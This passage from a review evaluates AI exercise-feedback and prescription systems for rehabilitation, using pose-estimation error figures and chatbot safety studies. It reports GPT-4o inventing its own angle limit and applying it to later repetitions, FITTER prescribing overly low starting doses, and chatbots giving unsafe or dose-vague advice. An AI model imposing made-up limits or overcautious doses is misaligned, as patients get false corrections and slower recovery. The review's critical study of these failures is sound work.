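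Patients can be harder to measure. Ji and colleagues warn that loose clothing, hidden body parts and extreme camera angles can distort the measurements. The volunteers in Yue and colleagues' study stretched their arms forward as they stood up, so their arms didn't cover their hips, but the example patient pushes on the arms of her chair, which may hide her hip from a camera at her side. Errors may well be larger for people who move stiffly or use a walking frame, but there is little direct evidence. Rode, Willi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of markerless human pose estimation methods for clinical assessment*, note that researchers have not tested single-camera methods extensively on patients.

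### A knee that bends to 85 degrees

Suppose an exercise requires a knee bend of 90° and the patient bends to only 85°. The software wrongly passes the repetition if its measurement is at least 5° too high.

The chance of this depends on the average error and the standard deviation, which measures how much individual errors vary. For squats, Yue and colleagues found that the angle was overestimated by 6.2° on average, and they expected 95% of errors to fall between −6.5° and +18.8°. If errors follow a bell curve, that range is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is about 6.4°.

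If the errors averaged zero, the software would pass about 22% of these repetitions. But the errors average out to an overestimate, so the table also gives the result with that overestimate included.

| Exercise | Average error | Standard deviation | Wrongly passed if errors averaged zero | Wrongly passed with the measured average error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squat | +6.2° | 6.4° | 22% | 57% |
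| Sit-to-stand | +6.4° | 4.2° | 12% | 63% |

The sit-to-stand figures probably fit this example better, because the volunteers' knees were typically bent by about 81° at the moment of measurement, compared with 131° in the squats. With either set of figures, the software would miss more than half of the faults.

The overestimate also makes false corrections rarer. A patient who bends to 95° has met the target. With the squat figures, the software would wrongly tell her to go lower about 4% of the time, compared with 22% without the overestimate.

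Averaging several repetitions would reduce the random part of the error but leave the overestimate in place. If the errors were independent, averaging ten squats would raise the chance of wrongly passing the patient from 57% to 72%.

A developer cannot correct the error by subtracting 6° from every measurement. When Yue and colleagues' volunteers sat still with their knees at set angles, MediaPipe overestimated the bend by about 11° at 30° and underestimated it by about 11° at 120°. At 90°, it underestimated the bend by 4.6°, although it had overestimated it during sit-to-stands. A correction would have to suit the exercise and the angle, and perhaps the patient and the camera.

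### Giving the measurements to a language model

Wang and colleagues took an early step towards this design with UbiPhysio. They recorded 104 people, including 61 with chronic low-back pain, doing 25 exercises and everyday activities in a room furnished like a home. Body-worn sensors supplied the joint positions. Physiotherapists helped turn the signs they look for in the clinic into 28 measurements, such as differences between the left and right sides of the body. The researchers trained a language model to turn this data into written descriptions, which GPT-4 used to give advice.

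Tang and colleagues tried to avoid the training by giving GPT-4o, a 2024 model, their few measurements per exercise directly. They tested this on two datasets of ten people each. In UI-PRMD, healthy people did ten exercises, each both properly and with mistakes. REHAB24-6 contains six exercises. The table compares the accuracy of different prompts with that of two conventional programs that the researchers trained on exercise data. LSTM tracks how measurements change over time, and ST-GCN also uses the connections between joints.

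| Method | UI-PRMD | REHAB24-6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, three correct and three incorrect examples | 68% | 63% |
| The same examples, with step-by-step reasoning | 72% | 70% |
| The same examples, with a probability that the movement is correct | 68% | 67% |
| The same examples, with a certainty score | 76% | 70% |
| The same examples, with reasoning and a certainty score | 64% | 67% |
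| LSTM | 87% | 60% |
| ST-GCN | 94% | 63% |

GPT-4o did much worse than the conventional programs on UI-PRMD, where good and bad repetitions differ more clearly. On REHAB24-6, it matched or slightly beat them once it had examples. But adding a fourth example of each kind reduced its accuracy on UI-PRMD from 68% to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

Prompts with similar accuracy can carry different risks. Half of the repetitions in UI-PRMD are correct, so sensitivity and specificity can be calculated from the published precision and recall. With a certainty score, GPT-4o found about 66% of the faulty repetitions and rejected 13% of the good ones. With step-by-step reasoning, it found about 78% of the faulty repetitions but rejected 33% of the good ones. A small change to the prompt therefore reduced missed errors but increased false corrections, although both prompts used the same measurements.

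GPT-4o's made-up limits were most noticeable when it reasoned step by step. When one person raised an arm sideways to 160°, GPT-4o marked this as much too high, based on an expected angle of 150°. The physiotherapists' criteria for that exercise may count anything *below* 160° as a fault. GPT-4o then applied its own limit to later repetitions in the same conversation, so one made-up limit could produce a series of false corrections. Fixed rules, as in the Google prototype, would avoid this problem.

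The certainty scores were not useful for detecting such mistakes. Most of GPT-4o's certainty and probability scores were between 0.8 and 1, whether its verdict was right or wrong. A system that referred only low-confidence cases to a physiotherapist would refer very few of the errors. However, given one correct and one incorrect repetition from UI-PRMD, the model gave the correct one the higher probability about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

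Tang and colleagues could test only the verdicts in this way. Neither dataset included feedback from physiotherapists, so the team judged the model's written advice by reading examples. Newer models, such as the GPT-6.1 Sol that Ding and colleagues tested on exercise videos, may well handle the numbers better, but they would still have no information about an angle that the system had not measured.

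### How BioCoach gets from a squat to a sentence

Ji and colleagues describe how their fitness coach, BioCoach, turns camera footage of a squat into advice. Pose estimation software first calculates 46 values describing the angles of 24 joints. It also estimates the person's height, weight, and chest, waist and hip sizes.

A small neural network then scores each joint for its relevance to the exercise and keeps the top 12. Another AI model, Qwen3-VL, proposed the labels used to train this network, and experts checked them. The selection stays the same for the whole session, so if a patient tires and starts to compensate with a joint outside the 12, the later steps will ignore that joint.

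BioCoach detects repetitions by tracking the angle of one joint, such as the knee for squats. It smooths the angle over time and looks for peaks and valleys that stand out by at least about 6°. It discards any repetition shorter than 0.8 seconds or longer than 5 seconds. That range may suit a fitness class, but a 74-year-old four weeks after hip surgery could take six seconds to stand up and sit down again, and BioCoach would then have no new repetition to assess.

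The developers built a reference movement for each of 23 exercises from sports science and expert knowledge. The program stretches or compresses each accepted repetition to the length of the reference, so that it can compare the same stage of both. This also removes most of the information about pace, so a patient who drops quickly into the chair may look much like one who lowers herself with control.

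BioCoach then checks the joints against limits. For each exercise, GPT-4 sorted the joints into those that should move and those that should stay still, and experts reviewed its choices. A moving joint must come within 5° to 10° of the reference at key moments, such as the bottom of a squat. A still joint may vary by up to 5°. These tolerances are about as large as the measurement errors in the validation studies, so some of the faults BioCoach reports will be measurement errors.

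Finally, the program writes the angles and faults as text, for example "Right knee flexion insufficient (85° detected, 90° required)". A knee 5° from its target should pass under the published tolerances, so this example seems to apply a stricter rule. The language model LLaMA-2-7B receives this text, along with features from the video and the body measurements, and writes the advice. When the pose estimate is uncertain, BioCoach keeps the last valid pose and adds a warning to the model's input, so the person exercising will learn of the problem only if the model mentions it.

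Ji and colleagues tested BioCoach on 74 videos and compared it with Stream-VLM, an earlier coach that does not use joint measurements. Another language model, LLaMA-3-70B, graded the feedback from 1 to 5. On a new version of the test, BioCoach scored 3.12, compared with 1.86 for Stream-VLM. For biomechanical accuracy, the scores were 3.26 and 1.72.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because Ji and colleagues made the new test with BioCoach's own measuring process. They used it to rewrite the corrections in the original dataset, so "Lower your body more" became a statement of the measured knee angle and the target. This makes it easier for BioCoach to reproduce the corrections, and if the process measured a knee wrongly, the "correct" answer would contain the same mistake. On the original feedback, BioCoach's lead almost disappeared, with a score of 2.56 compared with 2.45.

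In the new test, BioCoach's score for biomechanical accuracy fell from 3.26 to 2.04 when Ji and colleagues removed the angles and faults from its prompt. The language model clearly used the measurements, although the test can't establish that they were right.

### Comparing a student with an expert

*BoT-Feedback* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a larger part in the analysis. The system receives videos of a student and an expert doing the same movement. The model first names the activity and chooses which body parts to examine. It then compares the joint angles, speeds and posture of the two people, writes a correction, and checks it against the videos. In a basketball example, a vague instruction to follow through became advice to bend the knees more before the jump.

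The researchers tested 12 models on football, basketball and climbing, using 992 pairs of videos. The average score rose from 2.07 to 2.95 out of 5. Small models gained the most. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 2.15 to 3.59, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 3.25 to 3.88. None of the activities was a rehabilitation exercise, and a skilled athlete is a poor comparison for someone recovering from a hip fracture.

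Dong and colleagues call the result an expert evaluation score, but another AI model, Gemini 3.0, did the grading. It compared the feedback with a human coach's comments and gave higher scores for technical vocabulary, which may not help a patient. In a small study, 15 people, ranging from novices to experts, chose the full system 57% of the time, a version without the measurements 31% of the time and the original model 12% of the time. This supports the ranking, but people can prefer a specific correction without knowing whether it is right.

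The measurements also account for less of the improvement than the headline suggests. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers added the steps one at a time:

| Steps included | Score out of 5 |
|---|---:|
| Original model | 1.95 |
| Naming the activity | 2.28 |
| Choosing the body parts | 2.39 |
| Comparing the measurements | 2.78 |
| Checking the feedback | 3.07 |

The measurements added 0.39, about a third of the overall improvement. Dong and colleagues credit them with a gain of 0.83, but that is the total gain from the first three steps.

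When Dong and colleagues added the most random error to the joint positions, the score fell only from 3.07 to 2.77. Giving the model a randomly chosen activity name reduced it to 2.73. They take this as evidence that the system copes well with poor measurements. It may equally mean that the grader often failed to notice when the advice was based on wrong numbers. A confident correction based on a badly measured hip could be worse for a patient than a vague one.

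### Errors that grounding cannot fix

When a model's feedback is grounded in joint measurements, errors in the measurements carry over into the feedback. One correction in Ji and colleagues' test tells the person to bend the knee 5° more. Most patients can't adjust a joint that precisely, and the measurement may be off by more than 5°, so the exact number can make the advice sound more reliable than it is.

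A system can also measure every chosen angle correctly and still miss the fault. In Tang and colleagues' example, a patient lunges with an unsteady upper body. If the measurements cover only the legs, the model may rate the lunge as correct, while a physiotherapist would see the problem at once. Joint angles would not directly reveal the example patient's uneven weight either. Ji and colleagues hope to estimate forces and muscle activity from video in future, because some compensatory movements do not show in the angles.

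The reference may also be wrong for the patient. BioCoach expects the hip to bend by 90° to 100° at the bottom of a squat, which could exceed a limit her surgeon set. Jánošová and colleagues propose replacing the general reference with the patient's own movement. The physiotherapist teaches her the exercise, records several repetitions and marks the good ones. Software then uses the good repetitions to calculate the average angle and a tolerance for each moment of the movement.

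The software ignores differences within the tolerance. For larger differences, the error score at each moment is the excess divided by the tolerance, capped at 1. Suppose the patient's approved repetitions reach an average knee bend of 80° with a tolerance of 6°. A bend of 76° scores 0, a bend of 71° scores 0.5, and a bend of 68° or less scores 1. The score for the whole repetition is the average over all its moments.

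A personal reference suits a patient who can't yet reach 90°, and it may cancel some of the camera's error if the camera stands in the same place each time. It has to change as she recovers, since a bend of 95° in a later week would count as a large error against a reference of 80°. If she was already leaning to the left when the physiotherapist approved the recording, the software would treat the lean as normal. Jánošová and colleagues have not yet tested how well a reference works in later sessions. They built each reference from the same session that they used to compare good and bad repetitions, and their volunteers were acting out the mistakes.

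Good advice can also come too late. Gu and colleagues' system gave its cue an average of 0.2 seconds after receiving the last image and sensor reading it needed. That is fast, but the system needed data from the whole movement first, so the cue could help only with the next repetition. BioCoach likewise updates its list of faults after each completed repetition. Its timing score, which combines precision and recall for giving feedback at the right moments, was 54% on the original test, below Stream-VLM's 56%. On the new test, shortening the video window it uses from three seconds to two reduced the score from 54% to 42%.

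Speaking the feedback adds a further delay. A correction like those in Ji and colleagues' test, which gives the measured angle, the target and the change required, takes about seven seconds to say at an ordinary 150 words a minute. A patient who does a squat every four seconds will be well into the second squat after the faulty one when the correction ends. If she has already corrected herself, she may now overcorrect.

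Gu and colleagues keep their cues short and allow no more than one per movement. Fixed rules choose the cue using roughly the same priorities that Ye and colleagues describe, with safety first and pace last. Gu and colleagues did not test whether the cues improved anyone's movement. For a fault that recurs in every repetition, a short cue between repetitions may be early enough, and a longer explanation can wait until the end of the set. But if the example patient starts to lose her balance during a leg raise, even a cue that arrives a fifth of a second after the movement ends is too late.

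## Unsafe or unsuitable exercise advice

A system can describe a patient's movement correctly and still give unsafe advice, because safety also depends on the patient's surgery, other conditions, medicines and symptoms. Most of the evidence comes from written answers and exercise programmes. Experts have rated most recent answers and programmes as safe, but the failures often involve the dose of an exercise or a patient's individual circumstances, which are central to physiotherapy.

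### Bad advice about a good movement

Suppose the example patient does ten sit-to-stands with good form and the tablet detects this correctly. The language model could still leave out a precaution, such as holding the worktop, when it suggests a new standing exercise. It could also get the dose or the progression wrong. If it treats good form as a sign that she is ready for more, it may double her repetitions when she is already exhausted, or move her to a lower chair before her right leg is strong enough.

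The model may also lack information about a contraindication, a condition that makes an exercise unsafe for a particular person. Someone who breaks a hip at 74 may well have osteoporosis, and possibly an old spinal fracture that nobody entered into the app. If she mentions that her legs feel stiff, the model might suggest reaching down to touch her toes. The review *Challenges and dilemmas of exercise therapy in the management of osteoporosis* (2026) reports that American guidelines list bending the spine as a movement to avoid, and that an expert consensus considers general activity guidelines unsuitable for people who have had a spinal fracture. *The 2024 UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* is less strict and advises care with repeated, forced forward bending. Although these limits rest mainly on expert opinion, a model that follows general guidelines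 for older adults could put her at risk with advice that suits most of them.

Encouragement can be unsafe when a patient's pain is getting worse. If a patient types that her hip hurts more today, a model prompted to motivate her might reply that some soreness is normal and she should keep going. That is often true for tired muscles, but not for a surgical repair that is starting to fail. In Durst and colleagues' trial, the physiotherapist responded to rising pain by checking the exercise and making it easier if necessary. Most tests of written advice use single questions, so they don't measure how a model responds when a patient reports more pain each day.

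A better model might choose a better dose, but it could only take account of an unrecorded spinal fracture if it first asked the patient about previous fractures.

### Advice after a hip fracture

In *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling*, Hu, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot advice for older people recovering from hip fracture surgery. In May 2026, they put 42 questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao, a Chinese consumer chatbot. The prompt asked for accurate, safe guidance in plain language and a clear explanation of warning signs. Two orthopaedic doctors and an orthopaedic nursing expert judged each answer safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. An answer was unsafe if, for example, it contradicted the usual precautions after surgery or failed to recommend a professional assessment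 when the patient needed one.

The raters judged 199 of the 210 answers (94.76%) safe. All 11 failures fell on three questions.

The first was about getting in and out of bed soon after surgery. All five chatbots gave a general "good leg first" rule without enough detail about supervision, individual differences or how much weight the operated leg could take. From this rule, the example patient would know to lead with her left leg, but not what to do with her right. If her surgeon has limited the weight she can put on her right leg and she pivots on it to reach her walking frame, she could strain the repair or fall.

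The second was about tightening the thigh muscle with the leg still, a common early exercise. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek gave fixed or possibly excessive doses and did not adjust them enough for pain, frailty, tiredness, or heart and lung problems. The exercise is gentle and the example patient could do it perfectly, but if she does the full dose on a bad day, her tired thigh may not hold her when she gets up to do her leg raises.

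The third was about joint stiffness. Copilot, ChatGPT and DeepSeek suggested heat, massage or warm water without adequate precautions about timing, the wound, swelling or infection. If the example patient's wound has not fully healed, soaking it could cause an infection. If her leg feels stiff because it is swollen, massaging it at home could delay the discovery of a blood clot.

The unsafe answers were clustered, so a patient's risk depends on what she asks. If they had been spread evenly, a patient who asked 20 questions would have about a 66% chance of getting at least one. A question about nutrition produced no unsafe answers, while every chatbot gave an unsafe answer to the question about getting out of bed, so checking that answer with a second chatbot would not have helped. Two of the three questions that produced unsafe answers appear to belong to the study's group of eight on functional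 exercise. If so, 6 of the 40 answers in that group (15%) were unsafe, about three times the overall rate.

Hu and colleagues' choice of questions probably made the test easier. They started with 89 and removed 14 whose answers depended heavily on the individual or on specialist judgment, and another 11 that described a very detailed or narrow situation. These exclusions are reasonable for a study that needs standard answers, but a patient alone at home often has this kind of question. Hu and colleagues also asked for safe, evidence-informed guidance with warning signs in their prompt, which a patient is unlikely to do. They warn that their results don't show that answers to ordinary, unguided questions are safe.

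The answers were also hard to read, which affects safety because patients need to understand a precaution to follow it. Only 2 of the 210 met the American sixth-grade reading level (age about 11 or 12) usually recommended for patients.

### High scores and serious errors

*Large Language Models in Shoulder Dislocation* (Ayas, Sözlü and colleagues, 2026) shows how average scores can hide unsafe answers. The researchers put 65 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2. Two orthopaedic surgeons scored the answers to 28 medical and safety questions, such as when to get a scan. Two physiotherapists scored the answers to 37 rehabilitation questions, such as when to start strengthening.

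On the medical and safety questions, ChatGPT and Gemini scored higher than DeepSeek for accuracy and overall quality. On the rehabilitation questions, the researchers found no significant difference between the models, and each had a median score of 5 out of 5 for both accuracy and overall quality. Because most answers got the top mark, the scale could not show whether some models were better than others on these questions.

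The same experts later rechecked all 195 answers for errors that could affect a patient's safety or treatment. They found ten, seven of them in answers about rehabilitation.

| Answers with clinically important errors | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical and safety (28 per model) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rehabilitation (37 per model) | 0 | 1 | 6 |

DeepSeek's rehabilitation answers had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5, but about one in six contained an important error. In one answer, it recommended exercises that put weight through the arm without considering how far the patient had recovered. It also claimed, without support, that 90% of repeat dislocations happen when patients ignore their fear of a movement. The counts are small, and the experts added the check for important errors after the main scoring, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. But the results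 suggest that high scores don't make rehabilitation answers safer than medical ones.

### Complete exercise programmes

Writing a whole programme is harder than answering a question, because the model has to choose the exercises, how often and how hard to do them, and when to progress. *The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published up to June 2025. Of these, 14 (58%) found safety flaws, including exercises that were contraindicated for the patients concerned. This doesn't mean that 58% of programmes were unsafe, because the figure counts every study that found any flaw. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best models.

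More recent evaluations have used more complicated patients. In *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 to write exercise programmes for three invented patients: one with diabetes and obesity, one with knee osteoarthritis and a risk of falling, and one recovering from surgery for colon cancer. They ran each of three prompts five times per patient, which gave 45 programmes. Three specialists in sports medicine or clinical exercise science scored them.

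The average safety score was 3.69 out of 5 with a minimal prompt and 4.07 when the prompt referred to exercise guidelines and contraindications. It fell back to 3.69 with a third prompt, which required a separate box of safety information. These differences may mean little, because the specialists' agreement on the overall scores was only 0.139, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Some prioritised avoiding contraindicated exercises, while others cared more about whether the programme was practical and progressed properly.

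In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Generating Physical Exercise Rehabilitation Programs*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected many more answers but measured safety less directly. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, produced 1,476 answers about back, neck and shoulder pain and osteoarthritis of the hip and knee. Some questions came from Google searches, and others included the details of 50 real patients. Three doctors and two therapists rated 123 of the answers, and GPT-4o rated the full set. The human raters rated 54% as good and 38% as fair.

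The raters used DISCERN, a questionnaire about the quality of health information. The models scored badly on its questions about whether a text gives its sources and whether it explains what would happen without treatment. A programme could gain points by citing its sources and still contain an exercise that would injure the patient. Fu and colleagues also excluded people with fractures and people who had had surgery, so the results are weak evidence about the example patient.

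Prompting a model to act as a physiotherapist, as Tang and colleagues' system did, may make its exercise programmes slightly worse. GPT-4o rated programmes written under an instruction to take on a professional role about two points lower, on a scale from 16 to 80, than programmes written without it. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a clinician may leave out basic information that clinicians take for granted. The difference is small, but a patient exercising alone may especially need this information.

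#### Checking a programme against the patient's record

*A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real records. Its system, FITTER, used medical records and activity tracker data to write programmes for 300 people with cancer and 100 who had had a stroke. FITTER first lists the patient's safety limits. The language model then looks up guidelines and decides on the type of exercise, its frequency, intensity and duration, the weekly total and the progression. Finally, fixed rules check the programme against the limits and repair any violations they detect.

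In checks by another AI model, 98.5% of FITTER's programmes met all the safety limits, compared with 75.8% of those its underlying model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote from a plain prompt. The researchers removed FITTER's steps one at a time and repeated the test on the 300 people with cancer to find out which steps mattered.

| Version of FITTER | Programmes meeting all safety limits |
|---|---:|
| Complete system | 99.0% |
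| Without looking up guidelines | 82.0% |
| Without the language model's safety review | 76.3% |
| Without the rule-based check and repair | 62.0% |

The rules made the biggest difference, which is a good reason to use them wherever a limit can be written down, such as a maximum weekly dose.

Clinicians were less satisfied when they reviewed 80 of FITTER's programmes, with one clinician reviewing each. They judged 51 (64%) fully free of safety concerns, 27 partly free and 2 not free at all. They accepted 37 programmes as written, wanted changes to 35 and rejected 8. The AI model had checked each programme against limits taken from the patient's record, while the clinicians could also consider risks that the record did not contain. One clinician worried that a patient who took the strong painkiller fentanyl around the time of exercise might fall. Li, Lin and colleagues therefore describe the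 98.5% as a measure of how well the programmes fit the record, not how safe they are for patients.

Some errors involved information that FITTER already had. In 19 reviews, clinicians said the programme did not fully reflect the patient's equipment or goals, and one patient was told to use an exercise bike that was not available. In 14 reviews, they thought the starting dose did not match the patient's current activity, and at least one of these doses was too low. An overcautious programme is unlikely to injure anyone in the first week, but it can slow recovery. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and a larger one might make fewer of these mistakes.

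### Asking for the same programme 20 times

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one safe answer doesn't guarantee that the next patient will also get a safe answer. Lee (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for an exercise programme 20 times for each of six invented people (*Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*). One of them, a 70-year-old woman with knee osteoarthritis and a previous fall, is fairly similar to the example patient.

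The programmes for each person were similar in overall meaning, and all 120 contained warnings and precautions. However, for the four people with medical conditions, between 10% and 25% of programmes did not make clear how hard the strengthening exercises should be. The same was true of 3 of the 20 programmes for the 70-year-old.

The similarity measure would probably not detect a dangerous change in dose, because it converts each text into a list of numbers representing its general meaning and compares the lists. Two long programmes would be rated almost identical if their only difference was that one prescribed 5 squats and the other 15.

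In a second test, *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (Lee, 2026) compared three models on the same six people. Lee set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero. Each model produced 120 programmes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each programme for four kinds of safety wording: contraindications, precautions, symptoms to monitor and warnings. A programme with all four scored 4.

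| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Different texts among 120 programmes | 120 | 84 | 33 |
| Strengthening intensity unclear, people with medical conditions | 0% | 0% | 32.5% |
| Average safety wording score, out of 4 | 3.93 | 3.97 | 3.99 |

Even at zero temperature, GPT-4.1 never produced the same text twice. Gemini often repeated itself, and for the 70-year-old it produced only two different programmes in 20 attempts. Repetition makes a system predictable, but if the repeated programme contains a mistake, every patient who enters the same details will get the same mistake.

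The safety scores were too uniformly high to distinguish the models. Gemini scored highest even though its programmes were the most likely to lack a usable dose. This problem was worst for a 68-year-old woman with high blood pressure, diabetes, obesity and dizziness. Her programmes almost always had complete safety wording, such as sensible advice to stop if she felt dizzy. But in 17 of the 20, the intensity of the strengthening exercises was unclear, so she would not know how much weight to lift.

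Other research also found that models were weak on dose. In *Are large language models capable of generating safe and guideline-concordant rehabilitation recommendations*, a review of studies in orthopaedics and sports medicine, Gołembiewski, Mulski and colleagues (2026) found that models often left out the details of exercises and the criteria for progressing. In *Tests of large language models' medical competence*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 200 questions from a Chinese examination for rehabilitation therapists. All ten passed, scoring from 78.5% to 93.5%, but treatment dosage was one of four question types they often got wrong.

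### An earlier system based on rules

Before language models, some exercise apps chose exercises from a fixed library using rules written by experts. *Identifying the risk of exercises, recommended by an artificial intelligence* (Griefahn, Zalpour and Luedtke, 2024) studied one of these apps, made by the German company medicalmotion. Twenty physiotherapists looked at the details of 80 users and rated each of the 944 exercises the app had recommended to them as risky or not. The company supplied the data and is listed on the paper as an affiliation.

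The study reports that three physiotherapists agreed on a risk for only 0.08% of exercises, and concludes that the recommendations were almost free of risk. That percentage is misleading because three physiotherapists agreed on a risk for 14 of the 944 exercises, or 1.5%. The 0.08% seems to come from dividing 14 by all 18,880 individual ratings. One or more physiotherapists identified a risk in at least 247 exercises, or 26%.

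The result therefore depends on how many physiotherapists have to object. At most four of the 20 called any one exercise risky, so a majority vote, as in the hip-fracture study, would have passed all 944. But the minority may have been right in some cases. Most of the exercises were stretches and other ways of loosening muscles. Among these, patients found the ones that a physiotherapist had called risky less comfortable, rating them 4.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.56 for the rest. Comfort ratings for mobility and strengthening exercises did not clearly differ.

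These results can't show that rules are safer than language models. Only 12 of the 944 exercises were for strength, while both of the example patient's exercises are strength exercises. Griefahn and colleagues also defined risk as a possible increase in pain or discomfort, which leaves out falls during painless exercises.

The older design has some practical advantages. It can't invent an exercise, and it stops offering one that a patient has given the lowest rating. After the study, the developers added three rules and adjusted others to address the risks the physiotherapists had identified. A developer can also add an instruction to a language model's prompt, but would need to test whether the model follows it every time. FITTER combines the two approaches by letting the model write the programme and using rules to check it.

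### Why ratings are weak evidence of safety

In most of these evaluations, experts or other models judged a text, and no patient followed the advice. People did follow a model's programme in six of the studies that He and colleagues reviewed, but most of these people were healthy students or athletes. Ratings of a text can overestimate or underestimate harm, because a patient may ignore unsafe advice or already have learned the correct method in hospital, or may be injured despite safe advice if she skips the warning or exercises on a slippery floor. In the first test, Lee's 68-year-old would have had an average of 61 sentences about safety to read in each programme, and she could easily miss the one that mattered.

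Small studies also can't rule out rare but serious errors. In *Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation* (2026), experts gave DeepSeek's programmes for five invented heart patients an average safety score of 5.0 and found nothing clearly unsafe. With only five programmes, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as 45% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Even the 210 answers in the hip-fracture study are too few to measure an error that occurs once in a thousand answers, and an app with many users would produce that error regularly.

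The definition of "unsafe" also differs between studies. In the study by He and colleagues, a programme was unsafe if it left out the health checks needed before starting exercise. Griefahn and colleagues counted only pain and discomfort. Hu and colleagues counted a missing precaution and a dangerous instruction equally, so their 11 failures could range from a minor omission to a serious hazard, though most were omissions. The percentages from these studies can't be ranked against each other. They also can't be compared with ordinary care, since Hu and colleagues did not ask physiotherapists to answer the same 42 questions under the same rules.

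The harm an error does also depends on whether the reader notices it. Liu and colleagues had five junior therapists take the 200-question examination alone and then, a month later, with help from Doubao 1.5 Pro, one of the best-scoring models. Their average score rose from 76.9% to 85.8%. But on average, each therapist also changed three correct answers to wrong ones because they accepted the model's mistakes, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. A patient with no training would probably find such mistakes harder to spot.

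## How accurate the feedback needs to be and how to test it

Researchers have not agreed on how accurate automated exercise feedback needs to be. Several have proposed limits on errors in joint angles or on disagreement with physiotherapists, but none of these proposals sets a minimum sensitivity for detecting the form errors most likely to injure a patient.

### Proposed standards

*A Benchmarking Framework for Real-Time 3D Pose Estimation in Motor Rehabilitation* (Lorenz, Vereijken and colleagues, 2026) proposes three limits for software that measures joint angles. The average error should be below 5°. The angles should rise and fall with those of a laboratory system, with a correlation above 0.90. Setup errors such as poor focus should have an effect size below 0.3, where 0 means no consistent effect on accuracy and 1 means a larger error every time.

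Lorenz and colleagues tested MediaPipe against these limits with four healthy adults. With one camera in front, the average error was 6°, so MediaPipe failed the first limit but passed the second. In a two-camera setup, covering part of the body raised the error by 1.5°, or 24%. The effect size was 0.24, so MediaPipe passed the third limit on this point, although they still warn clinics to keep the whole body in view. Passing would not show that the software can accurately track a hip hidden behind the arm of a chair.

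Lorenz and colleagues take the 5° limit from a 2009 review of laboratory measurements of walking, which suggested that larger errors might mislead clinicians. They also cite an experiment in which physiotherapists watching squats and other simple movements could detect only changes of 12° or more. An app with a 6° error may therefore exceed the 5° limit and still measure angles more accurately than a physiotherapist can by eye, though a physiotherapist also notices pain, effort and balance.

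A small change in the analysis can decide whether software passes. *Can OpenCap deliver valid and reliable kinematic data for motion analysis?* combined 11 studies of a smartphone system and found an average error of 5.9°, just over the limit. Adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished lowered the estimate to 4.9°, within the limit, but this adjustment is unreliable when results vary as much as these did. Other reviews use different limits. *Validity and reliability of single camera markerless motion capture systems*, a review of depth cameras for measuring the shoulder, distinguishes acceptable differences from those above 10°. Five of the seven studies it compared this way had differences above 10°.

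*Musculoskeletal Digital Therapeutics and Digital Health Rehabilitation* treats an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) above 0.85 as clinically acceptable. The ICC compares the differences between patients with the differences between two measurements of the same patient, and 1 means perfect agreement. It can be high despite large measurement errors if the patients vary a lot. *Design and Development of Rehabi, a mHealth Telerehabilitation Platform* compared a phone app with a goniometer (a hinged ruler for measuring joint angles) in 14 people with a hip or knee replacement. The ICC for knee bend was 0.80, but 95% of the differences between the app and the goniometer would fall between about −28° and +18°. For hip bend, the ICC was 0.69 and the range was −26° to +22°.

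Errors this large make a safety limit hard to enforce. Suppose the example patient's surgeon has told her not to bend her hip beyond 90°. If the app's errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation for the hip is about 12°. Ignoring the small average error, the app would have to warn her whenever it measured about 70° or more to catch 95% of the times her hip actually reaches 90°. She would get many warnings about movements well within her limit.

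Vourganas, Stankovic and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Home-Based Rehabilitation Sensing Systems with Respect to Standardised Clinical Tests*, propose checking home sensors against established clinical tests, such as timing five sit-to-stands, rather than setting a limit in degrees. This is a good check of a system that reports times, but not of one that has to detect compensatory movements.

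Biebl, Rykala and colleagues (2021), in *App-Based Feedback for Rehabilitation Exercise Correction*, used physiotherapists' agreement with one another as the standard. They tested Motion Coach, a phone app from Kaia Health that uses pose estimation and fixed rules. Several of the researchers worked for the company. At a hospital, 24 people with hip or knee osteoarthritis did six exercises, one of which strengthened the same hip muscles as the example patient's leg raises. The app and two physiotherapists judged whether each of 552 exercise segments needed correction. To pass, the app's rate of agreement with the physiotherapists could be no more than five percentage points below their rate of agreement with each other. It passed, agreeing with them 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% between the physiotherapists.

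### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Motion Coach still missed many of the errors in that study. The table shows missed errors and false corrections separately, based on Biebl and colleagues' counts.

| Judge | Standard | Errors missed | Acceptable segments wrongly corrected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| App | Physiotherapist 1 | 31% | 13% |
| App | Physiotherapist 2 | 29% | 10% |
| Physiotherapist 2 | Physiotherapist 1 | 23% | 14% |
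| App | Both physiotherapists, where they agreed | 20% | 7% |

Even among segments that both physiotherapists thought needed correction, the app missed about one in five. The risk to patients depends on which ones it missed, and the agreement figure can't show that.

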